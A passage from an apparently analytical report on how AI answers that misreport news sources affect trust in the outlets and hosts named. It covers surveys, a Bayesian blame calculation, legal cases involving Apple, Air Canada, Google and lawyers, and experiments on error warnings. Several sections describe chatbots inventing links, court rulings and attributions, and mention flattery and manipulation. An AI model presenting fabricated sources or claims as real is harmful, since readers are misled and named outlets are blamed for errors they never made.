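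Other surveys give lower figures. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine, 33% said they always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary at the top and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which answers in a conversation.

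The polling company Ipsos ran that British survey of 1,000 respondents for a study by the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. The AOP's members want AI companies to send them more readers, so they have an interest in showing that few people click. Reeves's articles appeared in the comment section of Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists.

People also click for reasons other than doubt. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they want more detail, compared with 59% for search engines and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely to want to verify the news or find out about the source, so their clicks may be a little more likely to uncover a mistake. Someone who opens an article for more detail could discover a mistake by accident, but only if they read the relevant passage and remember what the chatbot wrote.

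### Trust and the chance of noticing

People who use chatbots are more likely than others to trust them for news. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else and 20% of respondents overall. In the nine-country survey behind the institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). The two surveys covered different countries and groups of users, so the difference between 44% and 72% doesn't show that trust rose.

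We can't tell from these figures whether good experiences create trust or whether trusting people are more willing to try chatbots. Either way, the people who see the most AI-written news are on average the least suspicious of it. But only 21% of respondents told Simon and his colleagues that they use AI because it gives them more reliable information than other sources, while 64% named speed and ease.

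In the 2025 survey, younger people were both more likely to say they click and slightly more likely to trust AI search answers, which gives some reason to doubt that people click because they distrust an answer. If trust and clicking also go together within each age group, many of the people who open the original aren't looking for mistakes. They may be more interested in the subject, or they may trust the answers because earlier checks turned out well. People who distrust the answers may ignore them and scroll down to the ordinary results, and so never learn whether the AI misreported anyone. A high rate of clicking would then overstate how many errors readers catch.

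People's trust in an AI's answer also varies with their trust in the source it cites. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that, in the AOP survey, more than 90% of people who completely trusted a cited source trusted the AI's answer. The share was about 25% among people who neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% among those who completely distrusted it. This correlation can't establish the headline's suggestion that the newspaper's name produces the trust, because some people trust most things they read, including newspapers and chatbots.

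On its website, the AOP adds that people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking if they trust the source it cites. Readers may therefore be least likely to discover mistakes credited to the outlets they trust most, which would spare those outlets blame but leave the readers misinformed.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 33% told the Reuters Institute that they ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. If such a reader notices a false claim attributed to a newspaper and asks the chatbot whether the newspaper can be trusted, the answer can influence whom the reader blames, even though the chatbot itself may have caused the mistake.

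### How much blame would be reasonable

The traveller who lost a bottle of perfume now knows that the airport still limits liquids, but has not looked for the newspaper article that the assistant cited. Either the article was wrong or the assistant misreported it.

Suppose the traveller expects the newspaper to get 3% of such facts wrong, and call the share of the time they expect the assistant to misreport a source *m*. For simplicity, assume that a misreported claim is always false. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the newspaper was at fault is:

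(1 − *m*) × 0.03 / [(1 − *m*) × 0.03 + *m*]

We can combine this with the tally from the first section to see how far trust in the newspaper should fall. If the newspaper was wrong, the traveller adds one failure to its tally. If the assistant misreported it, the tally doesn't change. The traveller's new estimate of the newspaper's accuracy is the average of the estimates in these two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. The table compares a familiar newspaper, with a tally equivalent to 100 past reports, and an unfamiliar one, with a tally equivalent to two. The traveller initially expects both to be right 97% of the time.

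| Expected rate of misreporting (*m*) | Chance that the newspaper was wrong | Expected accuracy afterwards, familiar newspaper | Expected accuracy afterwards, unfamiliar newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 96.3% | 73% |
| 5% | 36% | 96.7% | 85% |
| 15% | 15% | 96.9% | 92% |

A traveller who thinks assistants almost never misreport sources should mostly blame the newspaper, while one who expects a rate of 15%, as in the EBU's audit, should mostly blame the assistant. Both reason correctly from their beliefs, but the first underestimates how often assistants misreport sources. People who use chatbots for news tend to trust them, so they may be the most inclined to blame the newspaper. If so, telling them how often assistants make this mistake would protect newspapers, even if readers caught no more mistakes than before.

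The calculation also suggests that a well-known newspaper would lose little trust from one such mistake, while a small or new outlet could lose much more. Real readers may react more strongly than the calculation predicts, or may not think about the newspaper at all.

### Damage from mistakes that nobody notices

An outlet can also lose trust because a reader fails to notice a mistake. In a test by the Swedish broadcaster SVT, Gemini answered that critics "including SVT" accused Hungary's Viktor Orbán of undermining democratic institutions. SVT had only reported such criticism by others. A reader who believed the answer might decide that SVT takes sides in politics.

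The EBU collected other mistakes of this kind. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but answered that "according to" the site he had not. Several assistants invented links to broadcasters' websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link on a divisive subject would think NRK had quietly removed an article. Assistants also wrongly told testers from ZDF in Germany and RTP in Portugal that these broadcasters had no information on subjects they had covered.

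In these cases, helping readers notice mistakes would protect the outlet. With the false luggage rule, the same help could lead the traveller to blame the newspaper, at least until they found the real article. Some unnoticed mistakes might even raise trust in an outlet, for instance if a reader who dislikes Orbán is pleased to hear that SVT agrees. The effect on an outlet's reputation therefore depends on the content of the mistakes as well as their frequency.

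The broadcasters reasonably see this misreporting as a threat to their reputations, but the audit measured the AI answers, not how readers reacted to them.

### Testing the effect on the outlet

Trends in public trust can't show whether AI errors change trust in the news sources they misreport. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports the Reuters Institute's finding that trust in news is at its lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015, although trust in most individual news brands has held up. Many people dislike how the media cover immigration, inflation and international conflict, which may explain much of the decline. Only 10% of respondents use chatbots for news, so even a strong effect on those readers would be hard to see in the overall trust figures.

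Nothing in these audits and surveys isolates the effect of a misattributed mistake on trust in the outlet. An experiment could do so by showing people an AI's answer to a news question and randomly assigning them to one of six groups:

- The answer is right and credits outlet A.
- The answer is wrong and credits outlet A, and participants hear nothing more.
- The answer is wrong and credits outlet A, and participants learn that it is wrong but not who caused the mistake.
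- The answer is wrong and credits outlet A, and participants learn that it is wrong and see outlet A's correct article.
- The answer is wrong and credits outlet B, and participants learn that it is wrong but not who caused the mistake.
- The answer is wrong and credits outlet A, and participants learn that outlet A really did publish the mistake.

Everyone would then say who was responsible and rate the assistant and both outlets. The effect of being named is the difference in trust in outlet A between the third and fifth groups, since both learn of the same mistake and only the name differs. The fourth group shows whether the real article restores the lost trust. The sixth shows, for comparison, how much trust an outlet loses through its own mistake.

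The second group would show how many people notice the mistake unaided. People who miss a false luggage rule should trust outlet A about as much as the first group does, but people who miss a falsely credited opinion might trust the outlet less. That would confirm that unnoticed mistakes can do harm.

The experiment would need many participants, because the effect on a familiar outlet is probably small. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 1,570 people in each group. Including an invented outlet alongside well-known ones would test whether unfamiliar outlets lose more trust. Ratings taken straight after a correction may exaggerate the effect, so the researchers should ask participants some weeks later to choose which of several outlets to read on an unrelated subject.

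## Public incidents and who answered for them

Public incidents show what customers, news outlets, companies and judges do when an AI's wrong answer appears under someone else's name. Unlike in an experiment, no researcher decides who learns of the error or asks everyone the same questions about blame. The table lists the parties in five cases.

| Case | Who made the system | Whose name was on the answer | Who objected | Who answered for it |
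|---|---|---|---|---|
| News alerts, 2024–25 | Apple | The BBC and other outlets | The outlets and press groups | Apple, which withdrew the feature |
| Refund advice, 2022–24 | Not disclosed | Air Canada | A passenger | Air Canada, which had to pay |
| Scam allegations, 2026 | Google | Google, citing a law firm | Two publishers | Google, which said it would appeal |
| Invented court rulings, since 2023 | Makers of chatbots | The lawyers who filed them | Judges | The lawyers |
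| Voting answers, 2026 | Several AI companies | The companies and the sites they cited | A nonprofit and a newspaper | Nobody in law, though two companies replied |

### False headlines under the BBC's logo

In December 2024, some iPhone users received an alert with the BBC's logo saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. An Apple feature had summarized the BBC's notifications incorrectly. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, wrote that, as he understood it, a small Apple model running on the phone produced these summaries. If so, the BBC could not have seen a false summary before its readers did.

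The feature made other mistakes of the same kind. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists a BBC alert that named the winner of the world darts championship hours before play began, and another claiming tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Willison mentions a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, which the feature shortened to "Netanyahu arrested".

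When a chatbot misquotes a newspaper, readers can at least see that a chatbot is involved. Apple's alerts seemed to come from the outlets' own apps, so the BBC looked like the host as well as the source, and readers who had never heard of the feature had no reason to suspect anyone else.

According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the BBC complained in December, and Apple did not respond until January. Apple then promised an update that would make the AI's role clearer. Critics said this was not enough, and the feature later garbled a Washington Post headline. Apple responded by switching off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, but kept them for other apps, in italics. Silicon Republic, a technology news site, reported that the news summaries would eventually return with a warning that the feature was still in testing and prone to error.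 Users would also be able to turn off summaries for individual apps from the lock screen.

The campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted more than labels and asked Apple not to bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that companies have no systematic way to guarantee this apart from human oversight. So in practice, the group was asking Apple either to have people check every summary or to stop summarising news.

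Apple gave way within about a month of the BBC's complaint, without a court's involvement. The outlets had no formal power over Apple, but they could publicise the mistakes to a large audience.

### A refund that the airline did not offer

The best-known ruling on a host's responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The website's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within days. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

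The chatbot's answer contradicted the source it linked to, the page that set out this policy. Air Canada was both the source and the host. It did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision does not name a supplier.

An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. It still refused the refund and made three arguments in its defence.

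- **It was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot.** The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". A chatbot is part of the airline's website, he reasoned, and the airline is responsible for all of its website.
- **Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page.** Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
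- **Its contract terms protected it.** The airline did not supply the terms, so this defence failed for lack of evidence.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's reading of Air Canada's argument. The airline does not seem to have put it that way, so the case is weaker evidence that companies try to treat their chatbots as persons than its fame suggests. In a message to other private law specialists, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether well-drafted terms could shield a host, because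 it saw none.

### An accusation that no source had made

The parties are easier to tell apart in a German case. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, considered statements about two related publishing companies in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed supposed warning signs and included advice on what to do.

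The system had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article warning about one of those companies, which did not mention the publishers. Anyone who believed the overview would have thought that the publishers were swindlers and that a law firm had exposed them. The law firm took no part in the case, which suggests that misattribution rarely reaches court partly because the source whose name makes the claim credible may have little to gain by suing, or may never find out.

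The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews stated that the publishers were not to be confused with the dubious company.

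Google argued that it only displayed other people's information. Germany's highest civil court had previously held that a search engine need act only once someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that this rule did not cover the overviews, for several reasons:

- The overview put the results in its own words and order, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
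- Google could check an overview by comparing it with those pages, without having to contact the people who wrote them.
- People need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites over something those websites had never said. If Google did not have to answer for it either, they would have had little legal protection.

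The court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs but awarded no damages. Under the German rule the judges applied, the publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless, whereas Moffatt's claim depended on the airline's lack of care.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. That theory may not last, because the ruling is not final and Google said it would appeal, as Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The judges also reasoned more narrowly that even if Google had to check an overview only after a complaint, it had received one and had not compared the text with its sources. A higher court could therefore reject Google's direct liability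 for every overview and still rule for the publishers.

If the ruling stood, Google could remove the overviews in Germany and still have a search engine, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). A company whose only product is a chatbot would have nothing left to offer, and might leave countries that adopted the same rule.

### Lawyers who filed invented rulings

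Courts have been less forgiving of professionals who pass on a chatbot's mistakes. Lawyers in several countries have submitted documents citing court rulings that a chatbot had made up. The lawyer is in much the same position as a host, because the judge sees the AI's output through the lawyer. The named source is a court that never issued the ruling.

Blanchard and colleagues list several examples, including two Canadian cases in which lawyers used rulings invented by an AI tool. In a child custody dispute in British Columbia, a judge ordered the lawyer to pay costs and audit all their files. In Ontario, a judge told the lawyer to explain why the court should not hold them in contempt. The courts treated the invented rulings as the lawyers' failure to check and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. By May 2026, a public database contained 1,434 cases of invented or false material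 in legal proceedings around the world.

These decisions are consistent with Moffatt's, even though a lawyer and a passenger both believed a chatbot and only the lawyer was at fault. A lawyer has a professional duty to check what they file, whereas Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check an airline's website. A chatbot's known unreliability therefore counts against a professional who relies on it, but a customer misled by a company's chatbot may still recover the loss.

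### Chatbots' answers on voting

The fifth case is a test rather than a single mistake. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven AI services common voter questions, worded as in Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results for October. Of the answers on how to vote, 13.9% were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

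Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, blamed the companies and argued that systems that can't get simple facts right should not provide them. NPR published replies from Microsoft and Anthropic in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface rather than the ordinary app. The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on Claude's website.

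If some safeguards are in the app and not in the model, as Anthropic's reply suggests, other hosts may be offering a less careful system than Claude's website does. For example, a charity might build its own voting assistant on the developer interface, and visitors would get the less careful answers under the charity's name.

The source was sometimes at fault too. In October 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) found frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides, including a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Often the chatbot had cited a website that contained the mistake and seemed to be partly AI-generated. Readers would be right to blame the website, although the chatbot also deserves some distrust for citing it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both advertised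 partnerships meant to supply their chatbots with reliable election information.

The error rate depends heavily on what testers count as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were judged incomplete or outdated. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports a 2024 test in which most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. These figures do not measure a trend, because an incomplete answer may contain no false statement and the 2024 test used older models and expert raters.

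### Whether a warning protected the host

Blanchard and colleagues cite Moffatt's case as a sign that disclaimers give hosts only limited legal protection. That conclusion may well be right, but the case is weak evidence for it because the decision mentions no warning next to the chatbot. Air Canada relied instead on a correct page elsewhere on its website and on contract terms that it did not produce.

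In the Munich case, Google's lawyers argued that users can compare an AI overview with its links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true. But a false statement does not become lawful because a reader could disprove it, and German courts already apply this principle to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The judges also noted that the overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it.

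That last point leaves some room for a prominent warning to help a host. But a warning would not answer the judges' main argument, that Google had made the statement itself. They also saw a commercial problem with Google's defence, because the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone regarded the overviews as unreliable and checked every link. A warning strong enough to excuse the host would thus undermine the reason for offering the product. In practice, Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears, according to Pew Research Center research cited by Techdirt.

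A company can undo its own warning through its advertising. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the US Federal Trade Commission obtained $193,000 from DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence for the claim.

Apple faced a question of public opinion, and its promise to label the summaries did not satisfy its critics. Still, telling readers who wrote a headline serves a different purpose from warning them that it may be wrong. As with the traveller's newspaper, such a label could spare the BBC some of the blame when a mistake was discovered.

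### Complaints and rulings are not measurements of trust

None of the accounts of these five cases includes trust ratings from before and after the error, but readers could easily mistake what the accounts do contain for such evidence.

A complaint shows that a source fears for its reputation. Bright warned that errors like Apple's could further damage trust in the news media, and the BBC said in an analysis that Apple was harming the reputation of news organisations. Both claims are plausible, but Bright was making a prediction, and the BBC was one of the injured parties. The BBC may have lost no trust among readers who soon learned what had happened, and its public protest probably helped inform them.

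Rulings decide who must pay damages or stop the conduct, but they don't measure how trust changed. Moffatt's damages compensated for relying on one wrong answer and were based on the difference between two fares. The award would have been the same whether or not Moffatt trusted the airline's website again. The Munich judges considered how a reasonable reader would understand the overview, not how many people had stopped buying the publishers' books.

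Apple's case would have been the easiest to measure because the summaries were optional and ran only on the latest iPhones. A survey of trust in the BBC in November 2024 and again in January 2025 could have compared the change among people who used the summaries with the change among people whose phones did not support them. The difference between the groups would still have been smaller than the effect of seeing a false BBC alert, because many users of the summaries never received one and many people with other phones read about the mistakes in the news.

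News coverage also makes the other cases harder to interpret. Air Canada's chatbot is known to have misled one passenger about bereavement fares, but far more people must have heard about the ruling. If trust in the airline fell, the main cause may have been its human staff's decision not to pay a grieving customer.

### Why famous incidents are a biased sample

An error becomes famous only if somebody notices it, can prove it, cares enough to pursue it and finds an audience. Each condition favours certain kinds of error.

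Absurd mistakes are easier to notice than plausible ones and make better stories. Suppose that out of 10,000 wrong answers, 9,900 are plausible and 100 are absurd, and that the public hears of one in a thousand of the plausible ones and one in five of the absurd ones. The public would then know of about 10 plausible errors and 20 absurd ones, so two thirds of the known errors would be absurd, compared with 1% of all errors. Since strange mistakes seem to reduce trust the most, as in the experiment with the parenting chatbot, public incidents probably exaggerate how much a typical error reduces trust. They also leave out the plausible errors that people act on and never discover.

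Holding someone responsible for an AI mistake also depends on having proof of it, and a user who closes the window may have none. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The publishers had saved copies of the overviews, and two searches six days apart had already produced different texts.

Disputes are also more likely to reach a ruling when both sides are stubborn. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing a claim of $880, and would have had no case if they had accepted the coupon. When a host apologises and pays at once, there is no ruling. The published decisions therefore come from disputes in which a host refused to answer for its system, and they are a poor guide to how hosts usually behave.

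The database of legal cases has a similar bias. Opposing lawyers and judges look up the rulings that a document cites, so an invented one is unusually likely to be caught. The count of 1,434 is therefore not evidence that lawyers are more careless with chatbots than, say, accountants, whose figures may not get the same scrutiny.

Tests such as the one on voting avoid part of this problem, because the researchers choose the questions in advance and count the right answers too. But a test can't show how many people encounter the errors. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app in one week were about elections or voting. If a third of those had contained a wrong or outdated answer, the errors would have appeared in about one US conversation in 600. The company expected the share of election conversations to rise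 as the election approached, and an error about a deadline can keep someone from voting. Still, most Claude users would not have seen such an error, and those who changed their opinion of Claude because of the test must have relied on news coverage.

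## Experiments on warnings that AI can be wrong

Many companies display a warning next to their chatbot that it can make mistakes. Such a warning helps users if it leads them to reject more of the wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest aids for organisations to introduce, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider targeted warnings, which describe where a system tends to fail, more promising. The original experiments support general warnings somewhat more than the review does, and targeted ones less.

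### General warnings that changed little

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 fourth-year medical students read three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. A randomly chosen group saw ChatGPT's standard warning displayed prominently with the message. The switching rate was 15.9% with the warning and 15.3% without it.

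The paper's title claims more than its data support. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true effect could be anything from roughly halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them. The students also gave advice little weight to begin with (0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research), which left little room for a warning to lower it.

Every case was designed to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the experiment can't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those given the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059), which is one hint that the warning led to closer thought.

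In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) asked whether general distrust of AI protects people from a particular falsehood. In the first of two experiments, most of the 603 US adults read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some read it under ChatGPT's name with no warning, some saw ChatGPT's one-line warning after the article, and some first read a 174-word passage on why AI systems can be biased and make things up. Everyone then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with statements about the theory.

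The longer warning lowered trust in AI, but its readers agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who had seen no warning. The one-line warning had no significant effect on trust in AI or agreement with the claims.

In the second experiment, with 620 people, the article contained invented experts and statistics, and the longer passage warned of such fabrications. Trust in AI fell again, but the drop in agreement was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.25, p = 0.071). A different group read a short correction after the article, saying that fact-checkers had found its arguments misleading and listing criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly lowered agreement (d = 0.36) but not trust in AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in agreement, so the experiment doesn't establish that correcting works better than warning. People who received both the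 passage and the correction agreed with the claims about as little as people who had never seen the article.

A host can correct only the errors it has found, so corrections can't replace warnings. The longer passage might also have made people doubt true claims, but this wasn't tested, because nobody who read it went on to read an accurate article by an AI. Spearing and colleagues cite studies that found blanket distrust, in which people rated headlines as less accurate when a label said that AI had written them, whether the headlines were true or false.

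### General warnings that helped

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report reliance on good and bad advice separately. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. For about 100 of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the assistant might not know their full situation.

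The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. In the estimation task, "good" advice was closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate.

| What counts as following the advice | Good advice, no warning | Good advice, warning | Bad advice, no warning | Bad advice, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: switched to the AI's answer | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% |
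| Estimation: moved towards the AI's number at all | 91% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| Estimation: moved more than halfway | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
| Estimation: adopted it almost completely | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

On the logic questions, people who saw the warning followed less of the bad advice without following less of the good. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity rose from about 0.26 to 0.70 while their threshold hardly moved, which is the pattern expected from calibrated distrust. The warning also raised the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues tested two more elaborate aids as well, but neither significantly improved this ratio.

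This result is fragile. Judging from the published figures, each percentage in the logic row is based on about 60 to 110 answers, all to the same two questions. The ratio test was also one of twelve, covering three aids and four measures. If none of the aids worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be about 46%. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between people with and without the warning.

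In the estimation task, the warning appears more to have lowered trust in good and bad advice alike. The share of people who moved more than halfway towards the AI's number fell by 6 points for good advice and 8 points for bad advice, although neither drop was statistically significant. If an assistant gives good advice 80% of the time, drops of this size would lead users to follow about five fewer good answers and two fewer bad ones out of every 100 answers.

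An experiment that the review does not cover provides stronger evidence for general warnings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Six answers were true, six subtly false and six blatantly false. In one example, the true answer gave a colour as white, the subtly false version said pale violet, and the blatantly false version said neon green. Half the participants saw a note with every answer saying that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

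| Average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of false answer but did not change ratings of true answers. Its effect was modest. People recognised 32% of the subtly false answers as inaccurate with the warning and 25% without it. The warning made little difference to how often they "liked" and shared false answers.

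The conditions made the warning more likely to work, because two thirds of the answers were false and the researchers had asked everyone to judge accuracy. Someone using a chatbot to plan a trip isn't judging its accuracy, and most of its answers will be right.

### Why the same warning helps in one task and not in another

A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users identify which ones are wrong. They have to rely on something else, such as their own knowledge or noticing a flaw in the argument.

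Suppose a traveller expects an airline's assistant to be right 90% of the time, and a warning lowers that estimate to 80%. If the traveller can't judge individual answers, each one now seems 80% likely to be right, so the traveller has no reason to follow some and not others.

Now suppose that half of the assistant's wrong answers look odd to the traveller, and so do a tenth of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, the traveller would judge an odd-looking answer 64% likely to be right before the warning and 44% likely after it. A traveller who follows any answer that is more likely right than wrong would therefore start rejecting the odd ones after the warning and keep following the rest. The warning helps only because the traveller could already spot something odd. The gain is also small, because if the assistant really is right 80% of the time, the traveller rejects eight right answers in every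 hundred along with ten wrong ones.

A warning can do better than this if it makes people check the AI's answers more carefully, because they may then notice flaws they would have missed. That might explain the results on the logic questions, where participants could reread the text and check the AI's reasoning against it. They could not check a jellybean estimate this way, and the medical cases fitted both diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their readers knew too little economics to see what was wrong with the article. Nahar and colleagues similarly suggest that a warning motivates people to look for errors, which helps only those who know enough to find them.

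The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this account. Their students knew that the AI adviser might be wrong, but most of those who were unsure of their own answer and received no feedback still followed it when it was consistently wrong. The experiments had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have had some effect.

This explanation comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. A direct test would pair the same warning with both answers that people can check and answers they cannot.

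Even much longer instruction may not be enough to protect people from AI mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial didn't measure how much worse they would have done without it.

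### Warnings about where a system fails

A targeted warning can save users a lot of checking. For example, an airline's assistant might answer 100 questions, 20 of them about refunds, and get eight of the refund answers and two of the others wrong. A customer warned only that the assistant makes mistakes would have to check all 100 answers to find the ten errors, while one warned that it is unreliable on refunds could find eight of them by checking 20.

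*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested warnings that AI can be wrong with 225 people, who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each person judged 30 items alone, with an AI's suggestions, or with the suggestions and targeted warnings. The simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary items, but on only 40% and 20% of two difficult types, such as very short reviews or two similar woodpeckers. When an item of either type came up, the group with warnings saw how unreliable the AI was for that type.

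People with targeted warnings were more accurate overall than people who had no AI in two of the three tasks. They were not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without warnings, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Blanchard and colleagues summarise the results as better error checking and more appropriate reliance in all three tasks, which is more than the paper itself reports.

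The warning helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart fairly well on their own but did worse when they saw the AI's unreliable suggestions, and the warning removed that harm. In the other five difficult categories, people who saw warnings did no better than people who used the AI without them.

Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings about fake reviews failed because people did not know what to do with them. But the only possible answers were genuine and fake, so where the AI was right 20% of the time, anyone who always chose the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. People may not have taken the percentage literally, or may have been reluctant to always do the opposite of what the AI advised. On satellite images, participants were already about 90% accurate without help and caught many of the AI's errors on their own.

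The researchers also noticed that people who were warned tended to rely on the AI more for ordinary items, perhaps because its errors now seemed confined to known types. If that effect is real, a targeted warning can reduce both underreliance and overreliance, while a general warning is unlikely to do both. However, the two groups that had the AI did not differ significantly in accuracy on these items, and ratings of trust in the AI did not change significantly either.

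Warnings can also target a particular reply. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension in which a second AI model, normally from a different company, reviews each chatbot reply. It flags problems such as overconfidence, flattery and possible fabrication, and users can click on a flag to read the reason. In a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks. One had realised that chatbots might be inaccurate more often than they had thought. But the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. The reviewing model can also miss errors or flag correct answers, which makes the tool less useful.

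The timing of a warning may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compares warnings about manipulative chatbot behaviour given in advance with warnings given as it occurred. None of the warnings made people significantly better at flagging the manipulation, but the results suggest that a brief, well-timed warning can influence their later choices. Requiring a written response to the warning had no detectable further benefit. It is unclear whether the same timing would help people spot factual errors, which is a different task from resisting manipulation.

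### The case for keeping general warnings

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, a general warning added little to the time people spent on the advice, although they rated the advice as less helpful. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* argues that even small effects matter on platforms with hundreds of millions of users. It reports that brief explanations and reminders reduce the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

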